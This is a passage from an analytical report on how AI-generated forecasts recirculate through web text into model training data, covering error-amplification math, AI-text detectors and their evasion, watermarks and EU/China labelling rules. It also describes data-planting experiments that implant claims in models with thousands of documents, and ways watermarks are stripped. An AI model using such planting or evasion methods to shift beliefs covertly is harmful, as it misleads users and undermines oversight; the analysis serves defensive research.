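A small calculation shows how much a loop could magnify an error. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. Let $h$ be the average forecast in human text, $b$ the forecast of the last model, $s$ the share of the text on the question that comes from that model, and $d$ an error that each round of training adds. The next model's forecast is

$$b_{\text{next}} = (1-s)\,h + s\,b + d$$

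The forecast stops changing when $b_{\text{next}}$ equals $b$, which happens at

$$b = h + \frac{d}{1-s}$$

The table shows the total error, in percentage points, when every round adds one point in the same direction and the first model is trained only on text written by people. The last row is the accumulation case, where people write one batch of text at the start and every model adds another batch of the same size.

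| Text on the question | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from the last model | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 80% from the last model | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| All from the last model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | None |
| One human batch, one from each model | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | None |

If model output makes up 25 percent of the training text, close to the share of web pages with AI text that Visokay and colleagues estimate, the loop adds only a third to the original error. At 80 percent, which is conceivable for an obscure occupation with many score pages, it multiplies the error by five, though most of that increase takes several generations of models. In both cases, a steady supply of new human text limits the error. Without that supply, the error has no limit, even if each model's training data keeps all the earlier text.

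The formula uses $s$ for both the machine-written share of the text and that share's influence on the model, but the two can differ if machine-written pages are easier to learn from. In the formula, the error also rises ever faster as $s$ approaches 100 percent, whereas the losses Kovač's team measured in tweets levelled off when $s$ reached 50 percent. No one has measured which pattern numerical forecasts follow.

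The survey of existential risk doesn't determine $d$ either. The models' mean estimate is 6 points below the researchers' mean. If the loop had already settled, an error of −4.5 points per round would explain this gap at $s=0.25$, and so would −1.2 points at $s=0.8$. But the models' median is 5 points above the researchers' median, so even the direction of the error depends on whether the models are supposed to have learned the researchers' mean or their median.

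### How mixing narrows the range

The range of published answers can shrink even if the average stays right. Suppose that a new collection of text takes half of its estimates from the researchers in Kauk's comparison and half from the models. Its variance is the average of the two groups' variances plus the square of half the distance between their means, which gives a standard deviation, in percentage points, of

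$$\sqrt{\frac{23.0^2+4.6^2}{2}+\left(\frac{16.2-10.2}{2}\right)^2}\approx 16.9$$

The spread falls by about a quarter in a single step, from the researchers' 23.0 points. One researcher in 20 gave an answer above 70 percent. If no model did, such answers would make up about one in 40 of those in the mixture.

Asking a chatbot for its best estimate removes extreme forecasts at once, whereas sampling loses rare cases more slowly. The chatbot gives a number near the middle nearly every time, while a model that wrote articles in proportion to its training data would still occasionally produce a forecast of 90 percent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a related effect in their replacement chains, where the error rose faster when the models chose their words less randomly.

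### Feedback through people

The formula also treats $h$ as fixed, which assumes that people form their views without consulting models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a population settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

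In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which combines what everyone believes. The people assume that the AI has independent information, but it is partly repeating their own views, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Let $N$ be the total number of participants, $\lambda_1$ the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group is certain to miss the truth if

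$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Above this threshold, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so chance results in the first few rounds outweigh everything that comes later. With 100 people, trust only has to be slightly above 0.1 in each direction to cross the threshold. This is probably harder than it looks because, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to trust each member of a large group less. People also check facts, and models have sources of knowledge other than their users' opinions.

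The team then replaced the equations with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played the trusted authority and summarised what the group believed. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people got no new evidence and could consult only the summary of their own beliefs, so they had little reason not to converge.

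For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downwards after all three model updates they could test, as the hypothesis predicts if newer versions had learned from users. Among the most active users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

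None of this involves web pages, but it matters for them because people who write about AI also use it. If human authors move a fraction $t$ of the way towards the last model's answer before they publish, the limit of the error becomes

$$\frac{d}{(1-s)(1-t)}$$

With $t=0.2$, the lasting error rises from 1.3 to 1.7 points at $s=0.25$ and from 5 to 6.3 points at $s=0.8$. Limiting the corpus to pages by human authors would not remove this part of the loop.

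### What could break the loop

No experiments seem to have tested how to stop a forecast from circulating in this way, so what follows is reasoning from the model. A correction has to reduce the weight of earlier answers or cancel the error that each round adds.

New human evidence, such as a survey of employers or a study of hiring, adds text that doesn't derive from a model's guess, provided the people who produced it didn't start from such a guess. The effect is larger if many writers, including those who use models, report the result.

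Dated outcomes are stronger because they can show that a forecast was wrong. If 47 percent of jobs have not faced significant displacement by the end of 2030, employment figures will contradict every page that said they would. The old pages may stay online, but the training data for a model trained in 2032 will also include text about what happened. Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked even sooner. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of time horizons looked too low by March.

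Search at answer time lets a model use a recent source instead of what it learned in training, which helps only if the source is better. Sites that publish job-risk scores write their pages to rank well in search, so a model that looks up the risk to actuaries may find another model's number. The feedback loop then takes minutes instead of a training cycle.

Post-training can cancel the added error directly. A developer could reward a model for accurate forecasts on questions with known answers, or train it to give the source of a figure. But post-training models in similar ways can give them all the same error.

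These methods help least with long-range estimates of existential risk. People can survey experts again, but the experts' estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent, and they have no past cases to learn from. A search mostly turns up the same published estimates, and developers have no known outcomes to train models on.

Evidence that could correct such estimates also accumulates very slowly. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent over the next century, another puts it at 20 percent, and both spread it evenly over the years. The first gives five years without a catastrophe a probability of 99.5 percent and the second gives it 99 percent, so five such years would barely favour the lower estimate. A catastrophe would settle the question, but too late for anyone to correct the training data.

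## Finding machine-written sites with detectors

Developers could also weaken the loop by keeping machine-written pages out of the corpus, if they could recognise them. DeGenTWeb, which He and Govindan built with two colleagues, looks for ordinary websites whose informational text is mostly written by a language model. It judges whole sites because detectors make too many mistakes on single pages.

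### How Binoculars scores a text

DeGenTWeb gets its raw scores from Binoculars, the detector introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024). Language models tend to produce words that other language models also rate as likely, so machine-written text usually has low perplexity. But perplexity also depends on the subject. When Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the result had a higher perplexity than the average human text because few texts combine those subjects. A detector that used perplexity alone would have classified it as human-written.

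Binoculars corrects for this with two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it that follows instructions. It divides the text's log-perplexity by a second quantity, the log *cross-perplexity*, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at each point in the text:

$$B=\frac{\log \text{PPL}}{\log \text{X-PPL}}$$

An odd subject raises both quantities, so their ratio stays low if a model wrote the text. Human writing averages about 1, and Binoculars labels anything below about 0.90 as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73.

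The score measures how closely a text resembles what a model would write, which doesn't always reveal who wrote it. The US Constitution scores 0.76 because models have practically memorised it, and the detector's threshold classed three of the eleven famous human texts that Hans and colleagues tried as machine-written. They warn that misclassifying such texts may be undesirable when cleaning a training corpus.

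### Why single pages mislead

In its original tests, Binoculars caught over 90 percent of ChatGPT's text with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. Web pages are harder, partly because many are short. The score is an average over tokens, and an average over few tokens is noisy. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the effect. If a threshold has a false positive rate of $\alpha$ on texts of $n_0$ tokens, its rate on texts of $n$ tokens is

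$$\alpha(n)=1-\Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for a 5 percent rate. A threshold set to 5 percent at 200 tokens should wrongly flag 21 percent of human texts at 50 tokens and 36 percent at 10. The measured rates for Binoculars were 16.7 and 29.4 percent. Janga and Zhan could hold the rate at 5 percent by setting a separate threshold for each length, but Binoculars then caught only 59 percent of machine-written texts at 200 tokens and 22 percent at 50.

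Even a low false positive rate can produce many wrong flags if most pages are human. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of human pages and misses no machine-written ones. If a share $p$ of all pages is machine-written, the share of flags that are wrong is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-p)}{0.01\,(1-p)+p}$$

With 1,000 pages and $p=5\%$, the filter flags 50 machine-written pages and 9.5 human-written ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. At $p=24\%$, the estimate for the longer pages in Common Crawl, it flags 240 machine-written pages and 7.6 human-written ones, so about one flag in thirty is wrong.

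A false positive rate of 1 percent may be optimistic. Visokay and colleagues set Binoculars to that rate on test texts, but it flagged 3.0 percent of English pages from before 2022, and 6.9 percent of those with 500 to 900 characters. With a false positive rate of 3 percent, about one flag in eleven would be wrong even at today's prevalence of machine-written text.

For a training corpus, the share of wrong flags matters less than the human text that the filter removes. A false flag can damage a writer's reputation, but a developer with billions of pages can lose 1 percent of the human ones without much harm if the losses are spread evenly. The losses may be uneven, since Binoculars wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of .gov pages and 3.0 percent of .com pages in the old crawls. The careers handbook from the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives every occupation a page in the same format, so a detector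 that mistook this format for machine writing could remove much of the official information about jobs.

### From pages to sites

DeGenTWeb combines evidence from many pages of a site. It extracts each page's main text and keeps only English pages with at least 200 tokens. A quality filter then drops lines without closing punctuation and rejects pages that are repetitive or don't read like prose. Next, it discards any page that shares more than half of its content with other pages on the site, since a repeated disclaimer is little evidence of who wrote the rest.

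Binoculars scores 15 of the remaining pages. DeGenTWeb takes every tenth percentile of these scores, from the 10th to the 90th, and a simple classifier uses these percentiles to label the site.

He and Govindan trained and tested the classifier on sites of known origin. For human writing, they took 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014. They made machine-written versions of 1,172 of these by having a language model describe each page in a few sentences and then write a new page from the description alone. They also had models polish the text of 328 sites, and DeGenTWeb misclassified at most three of those as machine-written in any trial.

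The table shows how the error rates changed as He and Govindan added each filter. They repeated the test 30 times, and the rates were at or below these figures in about nine out of ten trials.

| Pages that the classifier could use | Human sites wrongly flagged | Machine-written sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 1.7% | 13.7% |
| Only those with at least 200 tokens | 0.82% | 6.0% |
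| Only those that also pass the quality filter | 0.22% | 1.4% |
| Only those that also share at most half their content | 0.12% | 1.5% |

The classifier missed 2.2 percent of sites from one commercial AI website builder and 2.6 percent from another, though it had not trained on sites from either. One of its few false positives was a site that hosts the Bible.

With 15 pages per site, DeGenTWeb misses about 1.5 percent of machine-written sites, or one in 67, compared with 15.2 percent when the classifier uses only one page. The improvement would be larger if errors on pages from the same site were independent. A threshold on the Binoculars score misses 13 percent of the pages on machine-written sites, so with independent errors, a majority vote among 15 pages would miss only about one site in 4,500. The comparison is rough because the classifier doesn't take a simple vote, but some sites probably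 have a style or layout that causes Binoculars to misclassify many of their pages.

If 5 percent of sites were machine-written, about one in 44 flagged sites would be a false positive at these error rates. The false positive rate may be higher in practice. A simpler version of the system, described in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), flagged 1.2 percent (16 of 1,315) of sites whose pages all predated ChatGPT.

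### Who runs the sites

He and Govindan applied DeGenTWeb to 117,069 sites from Common Crawl. Of the sites that first appeared between January and July 2026, 20.9 percent were mostly machine-written, compared with 2.0 percent of those from the second half of 2022. A site with an old address may still be machine-written. For example, CGS.org belonged to a non-profit centre for the study of government in 1997 and later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos.

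Of the machine-written sites, 79.6 percent had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising, affiliate links or a service to sell, but so did 59.9 percent of the other sites, and the category includes ordinary businesses such as plumbers who had a model write their home page. The difference in requests to subscribe or donate is more informative. Only 3.1 percent of the machine-written sites made such requests, against 8.6 percent of the others. The machine-written sites seem to earn money from single visits, as does a score site that attracts people who have just searched for their job title.

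Many machine-written sites also share an owner. Among sites that use Google's advertising service, 17.3 percent of the machine-written ones shared an account number with another site in the data, about twice the rate for other sites. The largest group has 18 sites and over 290,000 posts. Each site credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 sites have identical code and no advertisements, but link to sites that pay a Russian network to improve their search rankings.

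If one person used one prompt to produce 18 sites that all give the same date for human-level AI, they could look like 18 sources. A developer who detected one of the sites could use account numbers to help find the rest. But excluding every linked site would remove too much, since 24 of the 85 groups with shared accounts or affiliate tags also included sites that DeGenTWeb did not classify as machine-written.

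### Newer models escape

DeGenTWeb classified 25.0 percent of sites from the first half of 2025 as machine-written, but a smaller share of later sites. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with AI text grew faster after January 2025, so the drop probably means that DeGenTWeb's detector was missing more machine-written sites.

In September 2026, the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder. The researchers He and Govindan made 67 sites with the new version, and DeGenTWeb recognised none of them as machine-written. The median page scored 0.97 on Binoculars, close to the average for human writing, whereas pages from the old builder had scored 0.86. The best of the other open detectors they tried missed up to 43 percent of the new sites.

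DeGenTWeb was also tested on seven sites from each of nine newer models. It missed every site by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-6.1 Sol, but caught most of those by DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. Seven sites per model is a small sample, but the pattern is clear enough, and it helps explain why Binoculars did so badly on real web pages in the study by Visokay's team.

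Hans and colleagues suspected that Binoculars works on many models because those models all learned from similar web text in similar ways. If so, Binoculars should get worse as new models become less like the Falcon pair it uses. Visokay's team tried replacing Falcon with a newer Qwen2.5 pair, but dropped that version because it performed worse.

### The price of a better detector

Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites. It made no mistakes on 660 Wix posts and 660 pages from 2014, while any single threshold for Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5 percent of them. The test cost about $100. Checking 15 pages on each of 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

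Other tests of commercial detectors are also favourable, though some are too small to be conclusive. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts, but a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent would do the same 13 percent of the time. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but a much higher rate for Pangram when the label "mixed" also counts as AI use. A developer who wants to remove partly machine-written pages would therefore also remove more human text.

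General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text for less money than dedicated detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written a text. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate overall and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1 at its standard price.

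Checking a whole crawl would still be expensive. At the rates in these tests, a billion pages would cost about $200,000 with Binoculars, $27 million with GPT-6.1 Sol and $76 million with Pangram at the price He and Govindan paid. Sampling makes large sites much cheaper to check, since 15 pages are enough for a site with 900. A developer could also have an expensive detector label a few hundred thousand pages and train a small classifier on the labels, as Hugging Face did with Llama 3's ratings of educational value. The classifier would need new labels whenever models' writing style changed.

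### Why score pages are a poor fit

DeGenTWeb works well on long prose because its filters exclude almost everything else. Of the about 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan started with, only 9 percent had 15 pages that passed the filters. Score sites are likely to be among the rest, because many of their pages consist of a number, a table and a few sentences. The 2025 version also discarded pages with a high proportion of text in lists, tables or links.

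Another problem is that templated pages can survive deduplication but be too repetitive for DeGenTWeb to assess. In the earlier example of a site whose 500-word pages share a block of 300 words, FineWeb's deduplication removes a little under a fifth of the pages. DeGenTWeb would discard all the site's pages, because more than half of each page appears elsewhere on the site, and would give the site no label. More pages might pass if the changing words were scattered throughout the text, because DeGenTWeb looks for exact copies of whole passages.

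A developer could still run a detector on the pages, but the results for short texts suggest that it would be unreliable. It would make more sense to treat the shared template as evidence. Several hundred pages that differ only in job title and score are poor training data whoever wrote them, and a developer can find them without a detector.

DeGenTWeb is better suited to score sites that have a separately written article for each occupation. These are also the sites that deduplication leaves in place and that models may learn from most easily. But DeGenTWeb would probably miss the articles if a 2026 model wrote them.

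### Where the number came from

Even a perfect detector of machine-written prose would miss an exposure score that a journalist copied from a model into an article they wrote themselves. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with fiction. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote short stories, software reduced them to outlines, and 17 people wrote 50 new stories from the outlines without seeing the originals. When Desai and colleagues ran detectors on the new stories, Pangram 4.1 correctly labelled the prose human 96 percent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a model 98 percent of the time.

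That result is impressive, but a plot contains far more clues than a number. An "8.0" looks the same whether it comes from a survey of employers or from Gemini Flash, and neither test included copied figures.

The earlier example of actuaries had 50,000 tokens of machine-written score pages and 20 human articles of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose that ten of the articles repeat the score pages' number, and that a detector removes 90 percent of the machine-written text and no human text. The machine-written share falls from 71 to 20 percent. But the share of text that repeats the machine's number falls only from 86 to 60 percent, and even a perfect detector would leave it at 50, because the ten human articles would remain. In the simple model of the loop, where a share $s$ multiplies each round's error by $1/(1-s)$, the factor drops from 7 to 2.5, or to 2 with the perfect detector, so filtering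 by authorship would be well worth doing in this example.

Filtering out machine-written pages can also remove sound figures, such as an accurately reported official employment projection or METR's latest time horizon. Graphite estimates that about half of new articles are machine-written, while almost none from before 2023 are, so a perfect filter would remove about half of the newest articles and hardly any of the old ones. The filtered corpus would contain fewer guesses by models but a more outdated picture of AI, a subject on which a year-old description can be off by a factor of ten.

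## Filtering by date, source, label and topic

Developers can also filter pages by date, source, topic or a label that identifies AI output, without guessing who wrote them. Of these, only labels require cooperation from the companies whose models write the text and the people who publish it.

The table applies simple versions of these options to the earlier actuary example, which has 50,000 tokens of score pages and 20 articles by people, ten of which repeat the score pages' number. It assumes that four of the other ten articles date from before 2023, that software can read a mark on half of the score pages, and that a developer who chooses to add corrections writes 50,000 tokens of them.

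| Option | Tokens left | Machine-written | Supports the score pages' number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70,000 | 71% | 86% |
| Date: keep only text from before 2023 | 4,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Source: use score sites at a tenth of the normal rate | 25,000 | 20% | 60% |
| Label: drop marked pages | 45,000 | 56% | 78% |
| Topic: drop every page that gives the number | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Topic: add machine-written corrections | 120,000 | 83% | 50% |

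### Date

A web archive's October 2022 copy of a page can't contain anything written by ChatGPT, which came out the following month. The archive's date is more reliable than the date on the page, since most pages have no date and a site owner can backdate an article.

Researchers already use older text when they need human writing. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of how to recognise machine-written commercial pages, used 2,250 human-written blog posts from 268 company sites, in copies that the Internet Archive made between 2008 and 2022. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, limited to text from December 2022 or earlier where the sources allowed it. That is more than the 500 billion tokens Tice's team used to pretrain each model, but a tenth of Olmo 3's training mix. Both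 collections are reference material for research and were not meant for training a general assistant.

Excluding pages dated after ChatGPT's launch would remove a great deal of a general assistant's training data. In Pew's sample, 35 percent of pages dated after the launch showed signs of AI, so the cut-off would discard nearly two pages without such signs for each page with them.

The loss is much worse for AI than for most subjects, because nearly everything true about current systems dates from after the cut-off. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025 and every 3.6 months since, it has grown by a factor of

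$$2^{36/7}\times 2^{12/3.6}\approx 350$$

A model trained only on older text would learn nothing about this growth or about hiring in the past four years. It would still learn forecasts, such as Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate and the 2022 survey that put human-level machine intelligence around 2060. Date filtering would remove the risk of the model learning machine-generated forecasts, but the model's information would almost certainly be outdated.

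A milder version would accept any page from before 2023 but newer pages only from sources that someone has checked. That would keep METR's reports and official employment figures while excluding most score sites. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects a model's forecasts.

### Source

A developer can filter by source by excluding a site or using its pages less often. In the table, using score sites at a tenth of the normal rate lowers the machine-written share to 20 percent, as does a detector that catches 90 percent of their text. Filtering by source requires only a list of 100 domains, but the list would soon be out of date because a new domain costs a few dollars.

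Trusting whole types of site is less work but cruder. Government and university sites have much less AI text than commercial ones, but a rule that favoured them would exclude independent writers such as Ajeya Cotra, who publicly corrected a forecast within two months. Reputable sites also publish material they didn't write. The broadcaster WBOC's site, for example, carried a press release for a job-risk tool.

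#### Showing the model the address

Developers can also keep every page and tell the model where each one came from, which is called *metadata conditioning*. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a version that puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90 percent of training. The last 10 percent has no addresses, so that the finished model also works when users don't supply one.

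A model that never sees addresses learns an average over sources. If $x$ is a statement and $u$ an address, that average is

$$p(x)=\sum_u p(u)\,p(x\mid u)$$

Suppose score sites supply 71 percent of the text about actuaries and AI and give an 8 in 90 percent of cases, while other sites give an 8 in 10 percent. A model that learned this text perfectly, but without the sites' addresses, would give an 8 with a probability of 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.1, or about 67 percent. If it had also learned the addresses and the prompt began with a statistics agency's address, the probability could fall to 10 percent.

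An ordinary user doesn't type an address before a question, so the answer would move back towards 67 percent. The developer would have to add a trusted address to every prompt or post-train the model to answer as if one were there.

The published experiments measure general ability, and their results are good. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw full web addresses during training needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tasks of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic and format gave no such speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores could match the effect of addresses but coarse ones could not, which probably explains why the quality scores in the other study didn't help. Using addresses and detailed scores together gave no further gain.

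Training with metadata may make models worse at answering short questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested the method on artificial languages generated by formal grammars. Models trained with metadata did worse on some tasks because they were less able to infer from a short prompt what kind of text they were dealing with. A question such as "Will AI replace actuaries?" is also a short prompt, with no web address to indicate the kind of text.

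None of these studies tested whether a model gives less weight to a forecast from a poor source. Attributions within the text made no clear difference in the planting experiments. The experiment with reliable and unreliable tags suggests that a consistent address before every document in pretraining could work better.

### Labels

Labels on machine-generated text would make filtering by authorship much easier if they reached the corpus. Laws in the European Union and China now require such labels.

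Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that grace period has expired (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) took effect on 1 September 2025.

| | European Union | China |
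|---|---|---|
| AI company's duty | A machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | Visible labels on specified kinds of output, and file metadata |
| Publisher's duty | A visible label on unreviewed text about matters of public interest | Declare and label AI-generated content |
| Exemptions that matter here | Short strings of numbers, AI translations | Output without a visible label on request, if the user accepts the duty to label it |

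#### Does a score page need a label?

In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) counts economic developments open to public debate as matters of public interest. A page about AI's effect on a profession probably qualifies, so a site that falls under the Act and publishes such pages straight from a model should label them. The site doesn't have to label them if someone takes editorial responsibility and a competent person has reviewed the substance, including the facts; a spelling check isn't enough. Advertising copy is also mostly exempt, and a site selling nine-dollar reports might try to claim that exemption.

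Companies don't have to mark short sequences of numbers, so a bare "8.0" from a model has no mark for a filter to detect. Pages from before 2 August 2026 also need no label, including the first pages built on Karpathy's chart.

#### How a text watermark works

DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that the EU's voluntary code accepts a single layer of marking on free-form website text because, unlike a picture file, such text can't carry *metadata*, a record of its origin stored alongside the content. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the code requires watermarks only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens.

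A *watermark* in text is a pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at every position, in a way that depends on the preceding words. The model slightly prefers words from the favoured half, and anyone with the key can count how often they occur. If $g$ of $n$ tokens come from the favoured half, the count exceeds chance by

$$z=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

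standard deviations. Suppose the model picks favoured words 60 percent of the time. A typical marked text of 50 tokens then scores 1.4, which about 8 percent of human texts would reach by luck. At 200 tokens the score is 2.8 and the share of human texts is 0.2 percent, and at 500 tokens it is about four in a million.

This helps explain the 200-token threshold, but the threshold excludes much of the text that score sites use. For example, the rationales that came with Karpathy's scores are well below it. A site could put such short texts into a human-written template and publish hundreds of pages with no watermark.

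#### What survives copying

A watermark survives copying and text extraction if the words stay the same, but rewriting weakens it. If an editor's changes reduce the share of favoured words in a 500-token page to 55 percent, the score falls from 4.5 to 2.2, a level that more than 1 percent of human-written pages would also reach. Translation replaces all the words, and the translated page may not need a new mark because the Commission treats AI translation as a minor alteration.

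Visible labels are easier to lose. Under the code, publishers can use an icon with the letters "AI", and for text they can put the label in the colophon, the notice identifying who is responsible for a publication. Text extraction would drop the icon if it is an image, and the colophon may be on a different page from the article. C4's punctuation rule would also delete the written label "AI-generated" if it were on a line of its own, but keep the article.

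Some Chinese services put the label in the text itself. Caixin Global (2025) reports that text copied from Zhipu's chatbot includes a disclaimer. This report comes from a summary that is itself labelled "AI generated, for reference only", and a crawler could collect that label along with the summary. Users can easily delete such labels, although Chinese rules forbid malicious removal.

A label that does reach the corpus is useful only if the developer acts on it. Slocum's models learned plausible claims from documents openly marked as false, so a label alone probably wouldn't make a model discount a page left in the corpus.

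#### Who can read the marks

Coverage among large companies is good. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the code's section on marking. DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI aren't on the list, but companies that haven't signed must still obey the law. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*), so the marks should also appear on American sites. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can often switch a watermark off.

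Reading the marks is harder because each company can have its own watermark and detection tool, and DLA Piper notes that companies may restrict tools for text to verified experts. To clean a crawl today, a developer would need access to many competitors' tools and permission to run billions of pages through them. The code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies. Until then, the marks are more useful for checking a single article than for filtering a corpus.

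### Topic

A developer concerned only about forecasts could use a narrower filter than Tice's team did, one that flags passages that mention AI and give a probability, a score or a future date. This would catch machine-generated numbers that people copied into their own articles, which no authorship filter can do.

The same filter would also remove criticism of the forecasts, because an article that explains where "47 percent of jobs" comes from has to quote the figure, and so does Karpathy's warning about the chart. A classifier that could tell forecasts from discussions of them could keep some of this material, but it would need the judgment of a language model, which might already have learned the forecasts.

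The larger problem is that filtering can leave a model without information about AI forecasts. People will still ask about AI and their jobs, and the model would have to answer from general knowledge or search the web, where score sites compete for the top results. It may also be easier to mislead, since the planted facts that held up best were those the model had no earlier information to check against. Removing every forecast could put a model in the same position on the whole subject. That is an inference, but researchers could test it by planting the same forecast in two models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

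#### Adding corrections

A developer can leave forecasts in the training data and add documents that correct them. The planting experiments suggest that this would work, since 10,000 documents were usually enough for a model to start adopting a claim. At the price Slocum's team paid, 10,000 documents for each of Karpathy's 342 occupations would cost about $7,000. Together they would contain 1.7 billion tokens, or 0.03 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. A pretraining corpus might need more documents than those short training runs did.

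Deciding what the documents should say is harder. Nobody knows how many actuaries will have jobs in 2030. A correction can still state that Gemini Flash produced the widely copied score in March 2026, and that the score measures exposure and doesn't predict job losses. It can also give the official projections from that time. These facts should be its main point, not a caveat. Every figure also needs a date so that it doesn't look current a year later.

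The strongest objection is that AI companies would gain power over what people believe about AI, in which they have a financial stake. A company might want its models to tell users that AI is too weak to regulate, or so powerful that every business must buy it, and a few billion tokens could shift answers either way without any user noticing. If several companies wrote similar corrections, their models could agree even more closely than the 241 in Kauk's survey, without any more evidence for their answers.

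However, developers can't avoid this influence by doing nothing, because they already choose quality classifiers, decide which pages to repeat, and reward some answers over others in post-training. If they leave forecasts alone, whoever publishes the most pages has the most influence. Developers have a good case for adding corrections about who produced a number, when, and what has happened since, because outsiders can check those facts. They have a weak case for correcting the probability of an AI catastrophe, because they would be replacing other people's guesses with their own. Publishing the added documents would let people see which kind of correction a company had written.

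### What publishers can do

Publishers can make forecasts less harmful before crawlers collect them. The simplest step is to state the model, date and method in the same sentence as the number. A sentence such as "In March 2026, Gemini Flash rated this occupation's exposure to AI at 8 out of 10, with no human check" would survive text extraction and C4's punctuation rule. If the number is in a box and these details are in a note at the foot of the page, the two might be separated.

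Expired forecasts need a correction at their original URL. Deleting the page doesn't remove it from archives, and the Olmo 3 pipeline, which keeps the latest of several near-copies, would still use the last version with the forecast. If the publisher keeps most of the text and adds what happened, that pipeline should select the corrected version instead. FineWeb, which doesn't compare pages across crawls, would keep both.

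Publishers can also use a *robots.txt* file to request that crawlers skip some or all of a site. Crawlers can ignore the request, but *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that signatories to the EU's separate code for general-purpose models commit to publishing information about their crawlers, including how they treat robots.txt. A site that wants to show visitors a machine-made score but keep it out of training data could exclude only its score pages.

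Blocking crawlers helps only if the right sites do it. Score sites have little reason to block crawlers, while newspapers with paywalls often block them. If half of the 20 human-written articles in the actuary example were blocked, the machine-written share would rise from 71 to 83 percent. Anyone with real evidence about AI and jobs does more good by allowing crawlers.

### What search engines can do

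Search engines can reduce the incentive to make these pages. Google's spam policies forbid *scaled content abuse*, which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results. According to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), the rule dates from March 2024 and applies whether people or machines produce the pages. A related rule covers near-identical pages aimed at similar searches or particular cities. A site with a page for every combination of 925 occupations and 393 metropolitan areas would be a clear candidate for enforcement.

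PPC Land reports that since May 2026 Google has also said the policies cover AI-generated answers in its search results. This matters for the fast version of the loop, in which a model looks up a job and repeats another model's score.

Google's rules depend on a site's purpose and value, so the owner of a score site can argue that its calculator helps people. Google doesn't appear to have published how often it penalises such sites. A lower rank also doesn't affect the copies in Common Crawl, whose crawler follows links and doesn't use Google's results.

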